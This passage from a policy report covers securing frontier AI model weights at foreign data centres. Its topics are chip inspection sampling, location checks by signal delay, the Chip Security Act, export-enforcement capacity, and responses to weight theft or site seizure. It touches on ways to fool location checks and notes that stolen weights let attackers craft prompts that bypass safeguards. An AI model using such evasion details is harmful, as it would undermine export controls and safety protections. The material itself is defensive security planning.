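When the department ended the initiative, its national security chief, Matthew Olsen, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but he accepted that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful impression of bias. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers. The most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, but the same study found that more Chinese-born scientists were moving back to China. If some of them took valuable knowledge with them, the initiative helped cause the loss it was meant to prevent.

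Supporters of strict security can reply that this evidence counts against badly chosen prosecutions, not against compartments. Most of the failed cases concerned grant forms, while Ding's conviction for stealing from Google still stands. An access list applies equally to an engineer from Ohio and one from Wuhan. If a secret leaks, good access records can even protect foreign-born staff by showing that most of them never saw it.

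This reply is convincing for the rules up to ISL3. It is weaker for travel approval and relationship reports at ISL4, which take far more of an employee's time if their family lives abroad. At ISL5, access to the work depends directly on nationality.

### Signs that a programme is failing

CSET's warning about overreaction applies to companies as well as governments. A developer can check its own records for signs of too little or too much security.

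Unanswered warnings are a sign of weak security. OpenAI staff were raising concerns about security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some former employees were not surprised when the company found a recorder in its conference room four years later. Other signs are accounts that still work after their owners have left, access lists that only get longer, and exemptions for executives. Huxiu reports that security teams generally cannot overrule senior managers, who know and travel the most.

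A programme is too strict if people from one country wait longer for access, face more investigations or resign more often than colleagues in the same jobs. Investigations that almost never find anything are another sign. Researchers may also start using private chat groups because the approved channels are too slow, which leaves the company less secure than before.

If staff report fewer suspicious approaches, foreign services may have lost interest, or employees may be afraid of what will happen if they speak up. The company can find out which by sending testers to a conference to pose as overly curious recruiters and counting how many of the researchers they approach report it.

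## Inspecting sites and responding to a breach or seizure

Much of the security at a site abroad depends on promises by other people. The landlord agrees to keep out Chinese tenants, the operator agrees not to move the chips, and the host government agrees to keep its police out of the machine rooms. The developer and its home government need ways to check that these promises are kept, and a plan in case someone breaks them.

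### Checking the promises

Licence reports are the cheapest check, but the operator writes them, and a dishonest operator will report that it is complying with the licence. The reports are more useful when officials can compare them with records the operator does not control, such as the chipmaker's sales figures, the power company's meter readings or satellite photographs of new buildings.

Inspectors can count chips on site without looking at every one. Suppose a data centre should have 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and 1 per cent of the servers are missing. If the inspectors look for 300 servers chosen at random from the list:

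chance of finding a gap = 1 − 0.99^300 = 95 per cent

If only 0.1 per cent of the chips, about 100, are missing, the chance of detecting the loss falls to 26 per cent. The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves, on the day of the inspection. They should also have each server switched on and make its chips sign a message with their built-in keys, because anyone can stick a serial number on an empty case.

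To test whether the weights are safe, which a full count can't show, the developer can put a worthless file the size of a model on the machines and hire outsiders to steal it. The outsiders start with the pass and passwords of a partner's technician. The test measures how much of the file they get out and how long the developer's staff in its home country take to notice.

| Promise | Best check | What the check can miss |
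|---|---|---|
| The chips stay on site | Random count; location checks | Who is using them |
| No banned customers | Ownership records compared with network logs | Well-made shell companies |
| The site stays below its ceiling | Meter readings and satellite photographs | A change in the kind of work |
| Only approved software runs | Signed reports from the chips to the developer's home country | Physical attacks on the chips |
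| The weights cannot leave | Attempted theft of a dummy file | Routes the testers did not think of |
| The host stays out of the machine rooms | The developer's own seals and cameras | Entry by force, which they record but cannot stop |

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

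maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* works through an example with measured internet delays. A Japanese company buys a chip and says it is in Tokyo, and the nearest trusted server is in Osaka. If the chip really is in Tokyo, the reply takes 9.33 milliseconds:

9.33 ÷ 2 × 200 = 933 km

Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the chip is not in Shanghai. If the company has instead resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes 48.48 milliseconds and the limit is 4,848 kilometres, which takes in both Tokyo and Shanghai. The long delay gives investigators a reason to visit, but it does not prove that the chip is in China, because a congested network in Tokyo could also cause it.

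A cheat can easily add delay but can't make light travel faster through fibre. A short delay is therefore good evidence that a chip is near a server, but a long delay is poor evidence that it is far away. The distance limit is slightly less firm than this suggests, because radio and laser signals travel about 50% faster through the air than light does through fibre. At that speed, the Tokyo reply would allow a distance of 1,400 kilometres, which just reaches Shanghai. To exploit this, a smuggler would need an almost perfectly straight link across the East China Sea, and another trusted server in Tokyo would defeat the attempt.

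The check also depends on the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that anyone who extracts this key can let another chip answer in its place. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested a method that instead recognises a chip by tiny timing differences in its circuits. The method placed one Nvidia chip within 270 kilometres of its declared site and a newer one within 44 kilometres, which is precise enough to identify most countries but not to distinguish between buildings in Abu Dhabi.

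Location checks are cheap. IAPS estimated that a few dozen servers could cover the world, and that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add the function through a firmware update. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes a CSET study that compared locating chips by signal delay with satellite positioning, video calls, inventory software and other methods. Only signal delay and physical inspection met the study's standards. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay.

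That comparison is about smuggling, which is only part of the problem at a foreign site. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. If the Emirati police took over the Abu Dhabi campus, every chip would still pass its location check, because none would have moved.

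### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro with diverting servers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 9 December the House had included it in its final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months.

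An August 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year after enactment to start requiring the checks. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let exporters choose among signal delay, regular on-site audits, and certificates from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips. If the final law keeps the certificate option, American developers could vouch for their own foreign sites. That is a reasonable defence against smuggling, but no outsider would have to visit the sites with the most valuable weights.

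In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, said its representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

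Nvidia has also campaigned against "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, argues that the bill forbids them. The passage it quotes only rules out reading the act as requiring them, so a manufacturer could apparently still add one. Without one, a chip that failed its location check would keep working, and someone would have to go and find it.

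### How many sites BIS can inspect

BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65, its head told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). He described the existing staff as "spread too thin" and asked for 669 enforcement positions in total, up from 299. One officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025).

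The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* shows that these officials and their colleagues in the United States completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted abroad did about 88 per cent of the checks, or roughly 1,600. Divided among the 12 officers in post in June 2025, that is about 135 each, or one every two working days. At that pace, an officer has time to confirm that a machine tool is in the right factory, but not to establish whether a data centre's outgoing connections are secure.

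Nobody publishes a count of the foreign sites that hold frontier models. The 775 data centre projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues examined give a rough idea of the wider workload. Visiting each one once a year would take 42 per cent of BIS's checks, which also have to cover aircraft parts, sensors and everything else on the control list. Sites with frontier weights are probably a small fraction of the 775, so BIS could inspect them properly if it prioritised them and hired people who understand such sites.

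BIS officers abroad work from embassies and consulates and have no police powers. They need the owner's permission to enter a site, and often the host government's. Kurland (2024), then a BIS enforcement official, told the Senate that the bureau had put 31 parties in China on its Unverified List in 2023 because it could not schedule timely checks. Companies on that list find it harder to buy American goods, so the penalty works best on an operator that is still waiting for chips.

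Chavez expected the Gulf licences to give American inspectors better access. The bureau has since told Congress that it concluded partnership agreements with both countries that include "strong security conditions", but its annual report does not list those conditions. Chavez notes that the older agreement between Microsoft and G42 appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft runs, which leaves out G42's projects on other companies' technology.

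An inspection right does little if inspectors must apply for a visa three weeks ahead, because the operator can use that time to hide violations. The agreement should name the inspectors in advance, give them standing visas, and let them read the meters and logs and choose which racks to inspect. It should also stop further chip deliveries automatically if anyone turns them away. The UAE already accepts international inspectors at its nuclear power plant, so it is familiar with the idea.

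Better access would help more than better technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware, although others would need large investments.

### Whether Washington could halt work abroad

American regulators cannot enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi on their own authority. They can order an American company to stop a training run there, but they cannot order G42 or HUMAIN to do so. An order to an American company can take effect within hours, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did.

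Three proposals in Congress would give the US government firmer powers over frontier models, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Proposal | Main power | Likely effect on a site abroad |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | An American developer would have to answer for the model, wherever it trained it |
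| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could stop the release, but comes after the training |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Evaluators could watch foreign work from the company's home office |

The last column is inferred from how the proposals work in general, and their definitions may change. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, because an evaluator who sits beside the engineers can see a foreign run while it is under way. But Congress can't make the UAE let that evaluator into the building. None of the three proposals would make a foreign operator return a model it had copied. That would require an agreement with the host state, or enough US control over something the host still wants.

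The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, might give orders like June's a stronger legal basis. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* suggests that the act could let BIS control access to American models as well as chips, depending on its final scope.

### If someone may have stolen the weights

The developer first has to find out whether a theft took place. Its security team should work from the copy of the logs in the home country, because the thief may be an administrator at the site. They should also avoid the company's usual messaging system, which an intruder may be reading. They should copy a suspect machine's memory before anyone switches it off, because switching it off erases the evidence there.

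The size of the model file helps the team judge whether it was stolen. If the logs show 30 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing data, a two-terabyte model can't have left in full through that connection, but a copy compressed a hundredfold, to 20 gigabytes, could have. The team would still have to check for portable drives and forgotten cables, and it may never be certain. The developer should therefore decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on and who can act at any hour.

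Next, it should cut off access. It is safer to block all outgoing traffic from the site and then close every suspect account at once, because closing just one stolen account will alert the intruder, who may hurry or switch to another. If the theft is still in progress, blocking traffic may keep most of the file from being taken. Customers' requests can go to other regions in the meantime.

The developer should wait until then to change its keys and passwords, and should do it from clean machines. Otherwise the intruder will read the new ones. It also needs to compare the stored weights with their fingerprint, because someone who could copy the model may have been able to alter it. New keys protect future models but can't secure a readable copy that has already been taken.

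The developer should tell its home government within hours, even if it is unsure who was responsible. An intelligence agency may recognise a state's work in a breach that a company blames on a lone attacker, as OpenAI did in 2023. The developer should also tell the host government, unless that government is a suspect, in which case the home government should decide when to raise the matter. Under a 2023 rule, a listed company such as Anthropic must also disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general allows a delay for national security.

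Finally, the developer has to plan for a rival that holds the model and may use it to look for software flaws. The developer can run the same search first and warn the affected software makers. It should also give trusted defenders early access to the model, if they don't already have it. The public version needs new safeguards, because someone who can study the weights can work out prompts that get past the old ones. The developer can also check whether a suspicious new service is running the stolen copy by asking it questions that the developer's own model answers in an unusual way.

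The developer can't recover the weights or any training code stolen with them, even if a court orders a known thief to delete the files. The developer can only make the theft less valuable, by fixing flaws before the thief exploits them and by training a better model.

### If the host seizes or closes the site

In a seizure, the safety of local staff comes first. A technician who wipes a machine in front of the police could go to prison, so the developer should tell its employees on site not to resist or destroy anything. The developer should carry out the rest of the response from its home country or automate it.

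The developer should immediately stop supplying keys. The most reliable arrangement is a lease, under which each machine must regularly get permission to continue from a server in the developer's home country, perhaps every hour. If no reply comes, the machine stops work and clears its memory. Nobody has to send a command, so the lease works even if the host cuts the cables before the police arrive. A shorter lease gives the host less time with a running machine, but it also makes the site less tolerant of network faults. With a one-hour lease, a one-hour fault stops the site. The host's engineers could still attack the chips physically before the lease runs out.

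At the same time, the company should block the site's accounts from its other systems and withdraw software updates, technical help and spare parts. BIS can refuse new licences for the operator. A seized site would then decline slowly, because parts in large data centres fail every day and would be hard to replace. But the host could immediately load a free model such as Kimi K3 onto the chips and use them. Regulators could prevent that only if the chips needed permission to run. IAPS discusses chips that stop working when they cannot verify their location, but a seized chip that hasn't moved would pass that check, so the permission would have to come from someone who could refuse it. Few host states would pay billions of dollars for chips that the US government could switch off.

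The developer erases the stored files by destroying the keys to the encrypted disks, which takes seconds, whereas overwriting terabytes takes hours. After losing the building, it cannot check remotely whether the erasure worked. Unless it received confirmation before losing the connection that the machines had cleared their memory, the developer should assume that the host has the weights and also follow the steps for a theft.

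Then it has to move the work. Customer traffic can go to other regions, as after a theft, but a training run can restart only from saved copies held elsewhere. These copies conflict with the limits on outgoing data that protect against theft. The saved state of a run is several times larger than the weights. For 10 terabytes:

80,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

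80,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 80,000,000 seconds, or 2.5 years

An outbound connection slow enough to frustrate thieves is also too slow for backups. The developer can send encrypted drives by courier instead, or add a separate encrypted link that reaches only its home site, though it would then have to guard that link too. If the courier runs once a week, a seizure could set the developer back by up to a week of training, plus the months it takes to find replacement chips.

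The developer is unlikely to get the chips or the building back while the dispute lasts. Arbitration or political-risk insurance may eventually pay for some of them, but not for the lost time. The developer also can't take back what local engineers know, and some of those engineers may have little choice about working for the new management.

### What to arrange before building

Most of these measures are easy to include in a design and very hard to add during a crisis. A host that is still competing for the project will also accept terms that it would refuse once the equipment is installed.

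| Deadline | What must be ready |
|---|---|
| Before signing the lease | Inspection rights and standing visas; a ceiling in chips and megawatts; a ban on entry without notice; arbitration outside the host country; insurance |
| Before the chips arrive | A register of serial numbers; nearby servers for location checks; separate log and backup links; the developer's own cameras and seals |
| Before the weights arrive | Keys at home, on short leases; a fingerprint of the model; a tested copy elsewhere; reserved computing in another country |
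| Before staff start work | Written orders not to resist police; lawyers on call; plans to get people and their families out |

The developer should also decide in advance who can shut the site down. An engineer who first needs approval from several executives will probably act too late, and one who fears being fired over a false alarm may not act at all. The developer could authorize two named people on duty in its home country to shut the site down together without further approval.

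They also need practice. A few times a year, the company can cut the connection to the site without warning the operators and time how long it takes for the machines to stop, the traffic to move and the training run to restart from its copy. The first time, the machines should hold only a worthless model.
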